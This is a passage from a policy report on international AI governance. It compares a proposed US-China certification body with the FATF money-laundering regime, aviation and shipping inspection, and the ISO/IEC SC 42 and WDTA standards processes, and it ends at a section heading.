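Trade restrictions may also become less effective the more they are used. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that American controls pushed China into making its own chips, and points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was soon producing advanced processors for a Huawei phone. The controls did have this effect, but China has not replaced foreign chips and still needs to rent computing abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an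 American think tank, that this rented computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

The November rule could help Trager's body with monitoring. It requires data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, and the body would need the same information to trace a large training run to the country responsible for it.

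### Laws on paper

Trager argues that it would be easy to verify whether a country had adopted the standards, because its laws are public. The body could read US law to learn whether companies must report AI incidents, without sending inspectors. This would show that a country had adopted the standards, but not that it enforced them. A government can pass a reporting law and leave enforcement to a few officials with no power to issue fines.

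Some rules are not public either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents, "whose absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Assessors would face the same difficulty with the secret American arrangement for vetting new models.

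The 2023 paper proposes a good way to deal with weak enforcement. Assessors would judge whether a country's system achieved defined results and could reliably enforce its rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. They could ask how many incidents companies had reported, how many the regulator had investigated and what happened afterwards. If a regulator had received no reports, the companies it oversees might be very careful or very secretive, and data from cloud providers could help to show which. These data are weaker evidence when a developer owns its data centres, because it is then reporting on itself.

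Military projects are a harder problem because the 2023 paper covered only civilian AI, excluding systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes. A government could avoid the standards by moving a project from a company to its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues replied that companies were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. The standards would therefore cover most development as long as governments prefer to let companies lead, but strict civilian rules would give governments a reason to move more of the work under state control.

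### Models that anyone can download

A trade ban is hard to enforce on open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, without going through customs. A programmer in a certified country can copy a model from an uncertified country in an afternoon, modify it, and build it into a product that gives no sign of where the model came from.

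China's strategy makes this gap especially important. According to the Associated Press, China is pursuing wide adoption of its cheaper, open models, which have also gained ground with American companies. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) likewise describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Free models lower the cost of staying outside Trager's body. If our importer could replace $8 billion of its $20 billion in AI trade with downloaded models, it would lose only $12 billion by staying out. That is still far more than the $2 billion it would pay to comply when both powers are members, so it would join anyway, but expulsion would be a weaker threat.

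Members could still control much of the commercial use of uncertified models. They could ban companies from selling services built on them, and a bank or hospital would be unlikely to risk a fine to save money on software. They could also ban cloud companies from hosting them. Singh reports that Chinese developers already worry about an American ban on their open models, so such restrictions are at least conceivable.

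None of this would stop a terrorist group from running a downloaded model on its own machines. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so far more people can do it, according to the 2023 paper. For the worst dangers, a rule has to apply before the developer publishes the model, and only the developer's own country can impose it. Members would therefore gain more from China's membership than from trying to keep Chinese models out. It might be worth offering Beijing generous terms if it agreed to make its companies test models for dangerous biological abilities before releasing their parameters.

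### Two rival blocs

A strict trade ban could also split countries into two groups. The importer in the second table would follow the United States because it does most of its AI trade there. A country with $15 billion of AI trade with China and $3 billion with the United States would follow China for the same reason. The two groups would then trade less with each other, so each would have less trade it could threaten to cut off.

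China has the beginnings of such a group in WAICO. Some American analysts already see China's diplomacy as a contest for influence, including Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), who describe a Chinese diplomatic offensive on AI governance in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. If Trager's body began with American allies, Beijing would probably see its certificates as another attempt to contain China, whatever the standards required.

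Trager and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2023, when they suggested that the board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. This would give the US and China a say from the start. They also thought a small founding group could encourage a wider agreement, because the countries left out would know the others could go ahead without them. That works if the group stays open to any country that meets the standards. Limiting the ban to frontier models and the chips needed to train them would help, because a country could then fail certification without losing access to ordinary software.

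Two blocs might still be safer than no standards at all, if each made its own developers meet a reasonable minimum. But they could compete for members by lowering that minimum. Brazil would be an obvious target. It has signed the WAICO agreement, it is one of the middle powers that LaForge and Orr want to recruit, and since November it has needed American licences for most of its advanced chips. With three sides seeking its membership, Brazil could reasonably ask each of them for easier terms.

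## How the Financial Action Task Force enforces standards without inspecting banks

Trager models his proposed body on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet nearly every country has passed laws to meet its standards. Its main threat is to put a country on a public list of deficient countries, after which foreign banks may delay that country's payments or stop handling them. Good evidence shows that countries change their laws to get off the list, but the evidence that those laws reduce money laundering is much weaker. FATF has never listed the United States or China.

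### From recommendations to a public list

FATF began with a one-year mandate to fight the laundering of drug money. Its 40 Recommendations, first published in 1990, now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Each describes laws or powers that a country should have. Under Recommendation 10, for example, countries should make banks identify their customers, and under Recommendation 24, officials should be able to find out who really owns a company. FATF's roughly 40 members agree on the text by consensus. Most other countries had no vote on the Recommendations but belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow them.

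The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has only 65 people in Paris, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022). It can be that small because experts from other governments and international organisations do most of the checking, through what FATF calls mutual evaluations. These experts review a country's laws, then visit to interview officials and banks. The country's government can comment on their draft report, and FATF's members debate it before publication.

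Under FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology*, assessors give each country two sets of ratings. The first is for technical compliance, or whether the country's laws and institutions meet each Recommendation, and the grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. The second is for effectiveness, or whether the system achieves 11 results, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits. These grades are high, substantial, moderate and low. A country could have an excellent law against money laundering and still get low ratings for effectiveness because its prosecutors never use it.

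Poor ratings lead to a referral for closer review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country was referred if it fell short on 20 or more Recommendations, or on three of the six most important ones. It was also referred if six of its 11 effectiveness ratings were low, or if nine were moderate or low and at least two of those were low. The country then usually had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it. FATF began a new round in 2024, with a six-year cycle. Countries now have three years to fix their main weaknesses before they risk being named, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk based time sensitive evaluation cycle*.

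Countries on FATF's grey list have agreed to a plan and a timetable for fixing their problems. The black list is for countries with more serious problems, and in October 2026 it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures, which can include cutting financial ties, against Iran and North Korea, but only to check dealings with Myanmar more closely.

### Why banks do more than the law requires

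Grey-listing a country does not oblige an American bank to apply extra checks to every customer connected to it, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out. Many banks do so anyway because they fear their own regulators. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that fines for failures in money-laundering controls totaled nearly $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Regulators tell banks to look harder at risky customers but leave the banks to work out who is risky, and a list of countries is easy to put into a formula.

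To use invented numbers, suppose a bank earns $300,000 a year from handling payments for a small country and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine over one of those payments. Its expected fines are $1 million a year, so it will drop the business even if almost every customer is honest. A bank may therefore go much further than any law requires.

Some of the people this financial pressure harms have done nothing wrong. Morse said that Vanuatu and Nauru temporarily lost all their links to foreign banks, and that people in poor countries can find it hard to send or receive money. But the pressure also gives local banks a reason to demand stricter regulation, which is unusual for an industry. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad pressed the government to change the law.

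### Getting off the list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan for improving financial supervision, investigations and information sharing. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that officials strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns companies and increased prosecutions. On 19 June 2026 FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan. Assessors then visited to confirm that the reforms were working, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October.

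South Africa gives a clearer example of the laws a country changes, and shows that changing them may not be enough. In December 2022 it enacted two laws in response to a critical evaluation published in October 2021. One covered terrorism, and the other amended five existing acts on companies, trusts, charities and financial supervision. Companies had to record who ultimately owned them and report this to the government. FATF still put South Africa on the grey list two months later, because it wanted evidence that officials were enforcing the rules. The country had to complete 22 further tasks, many of them about investigations and prosecutions, before it left the list in October 2025.

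### What listing does to a country's finances

The largest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. They compared quarterly flows of foreign money into 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the grey list. Many other things affect these flows, such as exchange rates and American interest rates, so they used a statistical method called lasso to choose, from 2,842 possible control variables, those that best predicted either capital flows or listing. With those held constant, inflows around the time of listing were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent).

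For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that would be a loss of about $1.9 billion a quarter. However, lasso can control only for measured variables. If a banking scandal both caused the listing and drove investors away, the method could attribute the scandal's effects to the listing. Quarters close to a listing also made up only about 0.7 per cent of the data. When Kida and Paetzold changed how many quarters they counted as close to a listing, their estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent.

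*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect, between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. One of its methods compares flows just before and just after FATF publishes its decision. Slow changes, such as a weakening economy, should not cause a sudden drop on that date, so a drop is probably due to the announcement. This method misses any money that left earlier because investors expected the listing. The paper also found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after leaving the list, perhaps because banks that have closed a relationship are slow to rebuild it.

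Other researchers doubt that listing has a general effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the argument in Morse (2019), *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, that listing makes international banks move resources away. In Morse's data, lending from foreign banks fell by around 15 per cent. When Case-Ruchala and Nance later reran her analysis, they found that missing data had left only ten of the 47 listed countries in it. With all 47 included, the effect shrank to about 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. They also interviewed people who help banks screen customers, and learned that banks use many competing lists as well as detailed information about individual clients.

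A further test by Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant effect on bank lending, but the plausible range ran from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent. That range is compatible with both Morse's estimate and no effect. Listing probably hurts some countries, especially those that depend heavily on foreign banks, but nobody knows by how much.

Governments may comply because they expect to be punished, even if the punishment is often mild. This approach takes few resources, since FATF needs only a credible threat. But such a threat would work less well on a government whose economists can calculate what a listing would actually cost.

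### Better laws, but perhaps no less crime

Morse's evidence on laws is stronger than the evidence on capital flows. In 2009, before the current lists began, none of the countries that FATF later listed had strong laws against financing terrorism, while about 20 per cent of those it never listed did. Within 60 months, nearly all listed countries had such a law, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower to pass one than many poorer countries that were.

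FATF chose the listed countries because their laws were weak, so they had more to change, and many were also under direct pressure from the United States or the IMF. The comparison cannot fully separate these causes from the effect of listing. But listing probably contributed, because countries with fewer lawyers and officials than Germany moved faster than it did.

The laws have done much less to change what banks do. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) notes that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's rule that money laundering must be a crime. But in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst. These experiments directly measure how banks respond to suspicious customers, but they can't measure how much dirty money gets through because the customers are fictitious.

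The Basel Institute on Governance calculates from FATF's own ratings that average effectiveness worldwide was only 28 per cent, down from 30 per cent in 2021, even as technical compliance improved slightly. In the least developed countries, assessors rated 84 per cent of the results they examined as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. These scores reflect assessors' judgment and do not measure the share of money laundering that the system stops, on which nobody has good data. Terrorist attacks can at least be counted, and Morse said that countries have fewer of them after they pass a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. She added that the law may not be the cause, since a worried government will also be taking other precautions.

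This is discouraging for AI, because a safety standard would have to change what happens inside companies. A country could require every developer to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, but developers could still run the tests badly. An AI body that, like FATF, rated both a country's laws and their effectiveness would need to give more weight to effectiveness.

### Does the list bind powerful countries?

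The grey list has included some FATF members, such as Greece, Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States or China. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June, mostly poorer ones. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three from the Global North on an earlier version: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco left the list in October 2026.

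This does not prove favouritism, because neither the United States nor China met the threshold for effectiveness in its last published full FATF evaluation.

| Effectiveness ratings, out of 11 | United States, 2016 | China, 2019 | Level that led to referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or low | 3 | 8 | 9, with at least two low |
| Low | 1 | 4 | 6 |

China missed the first threshold for review by one rating. The United States did well overall, but its one low rating was for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, a serious weakness in the country with the world's largest financial system. FATF's formula gives each of the 11 results the same weight in every country, whether a failure affects a few million dollars or many billions. When the members revised their procedures, they rejected a lower threshold that might have brought some large economies under review.

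American policy on company ownership shows how much FATF can do without a listing. FATF's 2016 evaluation found the United States non-compliant with Recommendation 24, mainly because a person could set up a company without telling the government who owned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, partly to meet international standards, and companies began reporting their owners in January 2024. FATF raised the rating to largely compliant that March. In March 2025, the Treasury Department exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only some foreign companies still have to report. By contrast, a Chinese rule from November 2024 requires most companies to report their owners.

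FATF's criticism probably helped to change American law, but it couldn't stop a new administration from undoing most of the change. The United States faced no penalty like the one that South Africa faced. South Africa introduced a similar duty under threat of listing, and dropping that duty would have put the country's removal from the list at risk.

New reports on the United States and Mexico will test how FATF responds. Members approved them in October 2026, and ABC Color's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026) says FATF will publish them in December after checking their quality and consistency. Even a harsh report would be unlikely to lead to a listing soon, because countries have three years to fix their main weaknesses.

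FATF put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000, removed it in 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other members suspended it. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reports that FATF again took no action at its February 2026 meeting. FATF decides by consensus, so a few members that want to keep good relations with Moscow can prevent a listing. The European Union has put Russia on its own list.

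Politics is only part of the reason FATF would struggle to punish the United States. A bank in Singapore can stop dealing with customers in Côte d'Ivoire at little cost, but it can't stop dealing with the United States, because its customers need dollars and most large dollar payments pass through American banks. FATF's list works because listed countries risk being cut off from the centre of the financial system, a risk the United States doesn't face because it is the centre. China is less central, but it is such a large trading partner that few banks could afford to stop dealing with it.

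### Planes and ships

In aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that established ICAO, lets a state depart from most ICAO standards if it tells ICAO how its rules differ. Other states then know about the differences, and can refuse that state's certificates and licences if the rules behind them fall below ICAO's minimum.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared flight number. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023 and regained the top rating that September. It had a fairly clear incentive to do so, because its airlines were losing business on their most important foreign routes while American competitors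 could still expand.

A foreign regulator could not do the same to the whole American airline industry without severely disrupting its own citizens' travel, but it can refuse a particular American product. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, and the EU followed the next day. The FAA was still defending the plane as safe and did not ground it until 13 March. Powerful countries are easier to discipline one product at a time, because other countries don't have to give up everything they sell.

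Port inspectors enforce shipping standards even more directly. Under international conventions, they can board a foreign ship in their port to examine its certificates and, if they find signs of trouble, its equipment and crew. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. Many ships are registered in countries that do little to supervise them, so port inspectors do part of the job those governments neglect. Ships from countries that never joined the conventions get no better treatment. Port authorities in Europe and Canada also sort countries into white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detain their ships, and they inspect ships from the worst-ranked countries more often.

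These inspections work because a cargo ship has to arrive at a port somewhere. An AI model that its developer uses only internally has no equivalent point of arrival. The inspections also miss some ships, because warships are exempt and shipowners can avoid strict ports, as many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil do.

### What would carry over to AI

FATF's method depends on a few countries controlling something that others can't easily do without. In finance, that is access to dollars and large international banks, and in aviation it is the right to land. For frontier AI, the obvious candidate is computing power. But if the penalty for being listed as non-compliant were losing access to American chips and data centres, it could put pressure on Kenya or Brazil but not on the United States.

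Listing a country also works only if private firms are afraid to deal with it. When FATF began its present lists, banks already had to screen their customers, and regulators fined banks that failed to. American export controls already require cloud companies to screen customers, but not for safety. A law could fine cloud companies that rent large numbers of chips to developers whose governments don't enforce the AI standard. Cloud companies would then have the same reason to be cautious as banks, and might turn away a harmless Kenyan start-up rather than spend money investigating it.

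Cloud companies would have a conflict of interest that most banks don't. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop AI models. Refusing a customer out of caution could cost them some rental income but also remove a competitor, so they might refuse more customers than the rules require. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring them to explain each refusal and by letting customers appeal.

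Finally, someone has to be able to see the activity. A payment between countries leaves a record at the sender's bank and at the recipient's, and either bank can report it. A cloud company's records could similarly reveal AI activity, but not when a developer trains a model in its own data centre or someone copies a trained model. Banks miss a great deal of money laundering even with records at both ends, so an AI scheme with fewer records would probably miss more.

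FATF's method would therefore suit countries that host data centres for foreign developers, such as Malaysia, because they depend on imported chips and foreign customers, and those customers leave records. Listing could stop a developer from moving its training there to avoid American or Chinese rules, provided that those rules were strict enough for developers to want to avoid them.

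## The international committee where American and Chinese experts already write AI standards

FATF had to write its rules before it could list any country for breaking them, and a US-China body would have to do the same. American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. They have agreed on vocabulary, test methods and rules for managing AI inside a company. But SC 42 usually takes three years or more to write a standard, and it has not published one for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release.

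### How the two countries take part

SC 42 belongs to Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which writes information technology standards for ISO and IEC. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 in 2017, at a meeting in Vladivostok. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and held its second meeting in Sunnyvale, California.

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. ANSI votes for the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China for China. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observing members mainly follow the work. SC 42 had 37 participating and 23 observing members in October 2023 (Diab, 2023, *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*), and more have joined since.

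Americans hold more of the senior posts. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired the committee from the start. His term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Working groups under him draft the documents. In late 2024 a Chinese expert, Ning Sun, led the group on computing methods and an American, David Boyd, led the one on data, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

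ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists Michael Thieme of the United States and Lingzhong Meng of China as the editors of a document on how to measure whether a machine-learning model classifies things correctly. The choice of measure matters a lot. If 10 out of 1,000 medical scans show a tumour, a model that always answers "no tumour" is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every tumour.

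The document is a precedent for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, but it is an easy case because neither country reveals anything dangerous by explaining how to score a classifier.

### From proposal to publication

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how organisations should manage the AI they build or use. It took a little over four years to develop.

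| Date | What happened | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard | 0 |
| April 2020 | It approved a study of whether the standard was justified | 6 |
| October 2020 | It approved the project plan | 12 |
| November 2022 to January 2023 | The public in Britain could comment on the draft | 37 to 39 |
| 6 October to 1 December 2023 | National bodies voted on the final draft | 48 to 50 |
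| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC published the standard | 50 |

The first three dates come from JTC 1's record of SC 42's meetings. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) dates the British draft to 14 November 2022, and the AI Standards Hub gave 10 January 2023 as the deadline for comments. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), gives the dates of the last ballot.

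The process was slow because writing the draft took most of the time. Experts spent about two years turning the project plan into a draft for public comment, and it took almost nine more months after the British deadline for comments to reach the final ballot. National bodies comment at each stage, and the drafters have to deal with those comments. The final ballot lasted eight weeks, and publication followed within three weeks.

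### How many votes block a draft

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for both organisations, a final draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons aren't counted.

If all 37 participating members vote and nobody else does, ten negative votes block the draft because they exceed a quarter of the total. The other 27 members, or 73 per cent, still support it, which is more than the two-thirds required, so the limit on negative votes is the harder test. If 12 members abstain, only 25 votes count, and seven negative votes are enough to block the draft. Observing members may also vote on a final draft, which can raise the number of negative votes needed to block it. Turnout can be high. ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with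 Standardization* (2022) reports that 35 countries voted on a draft of SC 42's terminology standard.

EU countries can block a draft by voting together, but the United States and China cannot, even if both vote against it. In 2022, 15 of the 35 participating members were EU countries, and nine negative votes would have been enough. A standard that Washington and Beijing had negotiated for years could fail because nine EU countries, including small ones such as Luxembourg and Malta, voted against it.

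This makes SC 42 a poor place for two powers to settle a bargain, but it could still be a good place to take the result. Under JTC 1's fast-track procedure, a member can submit an existing standard directly for a vote on the draft, as China did with its Wi-Fi security standard. If the United States and China wrote a test method together and submitted it this way, they would skip the stage that took two years for ISO/IEC 42001. Other countries would get to vote on the method and would probably have more reason to use it.

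### What a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a dentist with a chatbot. The published text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. The organisation must then work through its risks:

1. It writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
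2. It assesses the likelihood and consequences of each risk, including the consequences for society.
3. It chooses measures to reduce the risks and compares them with a list in the standard's annex.
4. It explains in writing why it has included or left out each measure.
5. Its managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

Internal audits, regular reviews by management and a duty to correct failures follow.

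The first and last of these steps leave the most important decisions to the company. Suppose two developers test how much their models help people plan a biological weapon, and both find an uplift of 10 percentage points. The first company's criteria allow 5 points and the second's allow 20. The first company must act on the result, although its managers could still accept the remaining risk. The second can release its model with no further safeguards and hold the same certificate as the first.

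To get a certificate, a company hires an outside firm to check its management system against the standard. The auditors look at records and interview staff to see whether the company follows the processes it claims to have. They don't certify that a particular model is safe. The company also decides which of its activities the system covers, so it could include a customer service chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains its next model. A buyer therefore needs to check the scope stated on the certificate.

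Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate, and fifteen months later it announced Mythos. A regulator could not have learned from the certificate what Mythos would be able to do. At most, the certificate was evidence that Anthropic had a process for deciding what to do about those capabilities.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no capability threshold and no limit on training or on how much AI research a company may hand over to AI systems. It does not require a test of whether people could shut a model down. The word "control" appears throughout, but it means any measure that changes a risk, such as a policy or a log. These omissions are understandable because the standard also has to suit organizations such as dental practices.

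The certificate still has some value because a company that has to write down its risk criteria can't easily claim later that it had different ones. A joint body could add its own test and pass mark for frontier developers and leave record-keeping under ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors in many countries already know.

In October 2024, ten months after the standard came out, SC 42's requirements for the auditors that certify companies against it were still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2024). An AI body would do better to publish its standard and its requirements for auditors together, because otherwise companies can choose a lenient auditor while those requirements are unfinished.

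### Standards for models that no longer exist

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 16 days after BSI published the British draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The final version appeared nine months after GPT-4 was released. If another standard took as long as this one, a developer that releases a major model every four months would release about nine between the approval of the project plan and publication.

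This did little harm to ISO/IEC 42001, because a rule about who approves a risk assessment applies equally well to newer models. A test can go out of date much faster. If every new model gets full marks, nobody can use the test to tell which ones are dangerous.

SC 42 has a quicker type of document, the technical specification, which does not go through the full series of national ballots. Even so, one specification, on keeping automated AI systems controllable, took three years to go from an agreement to hold the first ballot, in April 2021, to publication, in April 2024. Its editor, Xiaoqi Cao, is Chinese. It covers how to observe what a system is doing and how to transfer control of it, so it addresses the fear of losing control more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) describes the specification as a basic framework of principles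 and approaches, and it is not a test that a frontier model could fail.

The same plan lists amendments for generative AI and work on human oversight. It also mentions a possible standard on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but in September 2024 members were still discussing whether to propose it. Amendments can also take years. At one meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a target of publishing an amendment two and a half years later, in October 2026.

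The committee has kept meeting since then. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2026) lists a meeting in Delhi, and JTC 1 itself met in Chengdu, China, in November 2025. Two drafts relevant to frontier AI have reached national bodies for comment. ISO/IEC 42102 would give people a common way to describe what an AI system can do, and ISO/IEC 42007 would guide those who design certification schemes. A safety threshold would need both, but neither draft sets one, and SC 42 has no known project to do so or to limit recursive self-improvement.

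Splitting the standard could avoid the delay. SC 42 could vote on the parts that change slowly, such as how many people a test needs and what a report must contain. A smaller group of testers could then replace the questions and adjust the pass mark every few months. But this would move the most important decisions away from the national bodies, and governments would want a say in who sat in the smaller group.

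### The standard from Ant, Google and Meta

Company experts can write a standard much faster when no country has to approve it. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation, was founded in Geneva in April 2023. In September 2024, 17 months later, it published its third AI standard, which covers supply chain security for large language models.

TechRadar's *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition* credits the Chinese companies Ant, Baidu and Tencent and the American companies Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its statement that "China and the US have collaborated" suggests an agreement between governments. AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security* (2024), the announcement by Ant's own technology team, is worded more carefully. It credits experts from Ant, Google, Meta, Microsoft,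 the Canadian company Private AI and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

The supply-chain standard shows that specialists from rival countries can agree on good security practice. It doesn't show that Google and Tencent have agreed to anything, because an expert can help write a document without committing an employer to follow it. Headlines also presented the WDTA's two earlier standards as joint work by Chinese and American companies, but South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* reports that Ant employees wrote one and researchers from Nvidia and elsewhere wrote the other.

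The document covers risks such as data leaks, model tampering and suppliers that break the rules. *Large Language Model Security Requirements for Supply Chain*, a summary by the security company Precize, picks out three main ideas. Developers should keep a bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, such as its training data and software. Systems should check every request, even one from inside the company's network. Someone should also monitor and audit security continuously.

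If researchers found that someone had tampered with a free model, a hospital could check the bill of materials for a chatbot it had bought to see whether the chatbot was built on that model. The American and Chinese companies all benefit, since any of them can be harmed by a tampered component. The standard does not require them to hold back a capability that a rival might then develop first.

There is little sign that anyone has adopted the standard. No government is known to require it, and none of the companies whose experts contributed is known to have had an outside audit against it. The WDTA has moved on to a standard for testing AI agents, which TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025) describes as the fourth in a "certification suite". But a certificate matters only if a customer or regulator asks for it. The WDTA could publish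 quickly partly because nobody had much to lose from its standards.

### Does China control the standards bodies?

Critics of China's role in international standards worry less about cooperation like this than about the Chinese government using companies to get the standards it wants. The best-known dispute over AI standards arose at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments but where companies can also take part. In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance.

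ITU standards are voluntary, but many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt them as policy. A ministry that copied one into a tender for street cameras might favour the Chinese companies that had written it. The standard might also make police surveillance look like a normal technical service. But a government that wants to watch its citizens can buy the cameras without the ITU's permission, so the proposals probably affected who sold the equipment more than whether governments used it.

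Chinese companies are still active there, sometimes alongside organizations from other countries. ITU-T's *Output* (2025), a December 2025 proposal for guidelines on protecting the data in large language models, lists contacts at China Unicom, China Mobile, and Korean and Japanese research institutes.

An episode in the mobile phone industry gives some support to the accusation that Beijing directs votes. In 2016, companies in 3GPP, the group that writes mobile standards, had to choose between coding methods for 5G, including one backed by Huawei and one backed by the American company Qualcomm. Lenovo, a Chinese company, supported Qualcomm's method in an early vote. When this became widely known in China in 2018, internet users called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder publicly defended the company and said that Chinese firms should stand together. Nobody has shown that the government gave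 an order, but after that scandal a Chinese company would think hard before voting against Huawei again.

Directed voting could work in 3GPP, where companies vote, but it would achieve very little in SC 42, where fifty Chinese companies would share one vote. To block a draft, China would need nine other countries to vote with it. Russia and Kenya, which have both signed the WAICO agreement, were participating members in 2022, but even with their support China would be seven votes short.

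China could have more influence over the drafting. Research by Büthe and Mattli on ISO and IEC found that countries do best when their experts hear about proposals early and present a single position, which should suit China's centrally organised system better than America's private one. SC 42's 2022 plan, which allows a rough check, lists 29 projects with a named editor. Five had a Chinese editor or co-editor, the same number as Japan, and twelve had one from a European country. The United States had only one, the classification document it shared with China. Editors have to reflect other countries' comments, so these counts don't measure control, but they don't suggest that China dominates the drafting. The Chinese-edited projects covered subjects such as data quality and computing hardware, and none was about surveillance.

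Chinese proposals can also fail. In 2019 Huawei and its partners asked the ITU to work on "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. Western governments and internet engineers objected that it would give states more control over networks, and opposing countries within the ITU kept it from winning enough support to go ahead.

The Trump administration wants to stay in international standards bodies and compete with China there. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in international bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". That policy allows American officials to sit on a committee with Chinese officials, but it gives them a reason to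 treat Chinese drafts as threats before reading them.

The government also has limited control over American participation in SC 42, because ANSI is private and many of the experts work for companies. Those companies will pay for years of meetings only if the result affects what they can sell. A company that expects a standard to stay voluntary can leave the work to others. If the United States wants more than one editor in 29, it could pay for experts from universities and small firms to attend, which would cost very little compared with CAISI's budget.

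## The Wi-Fi security dispute and what trade law can enforce

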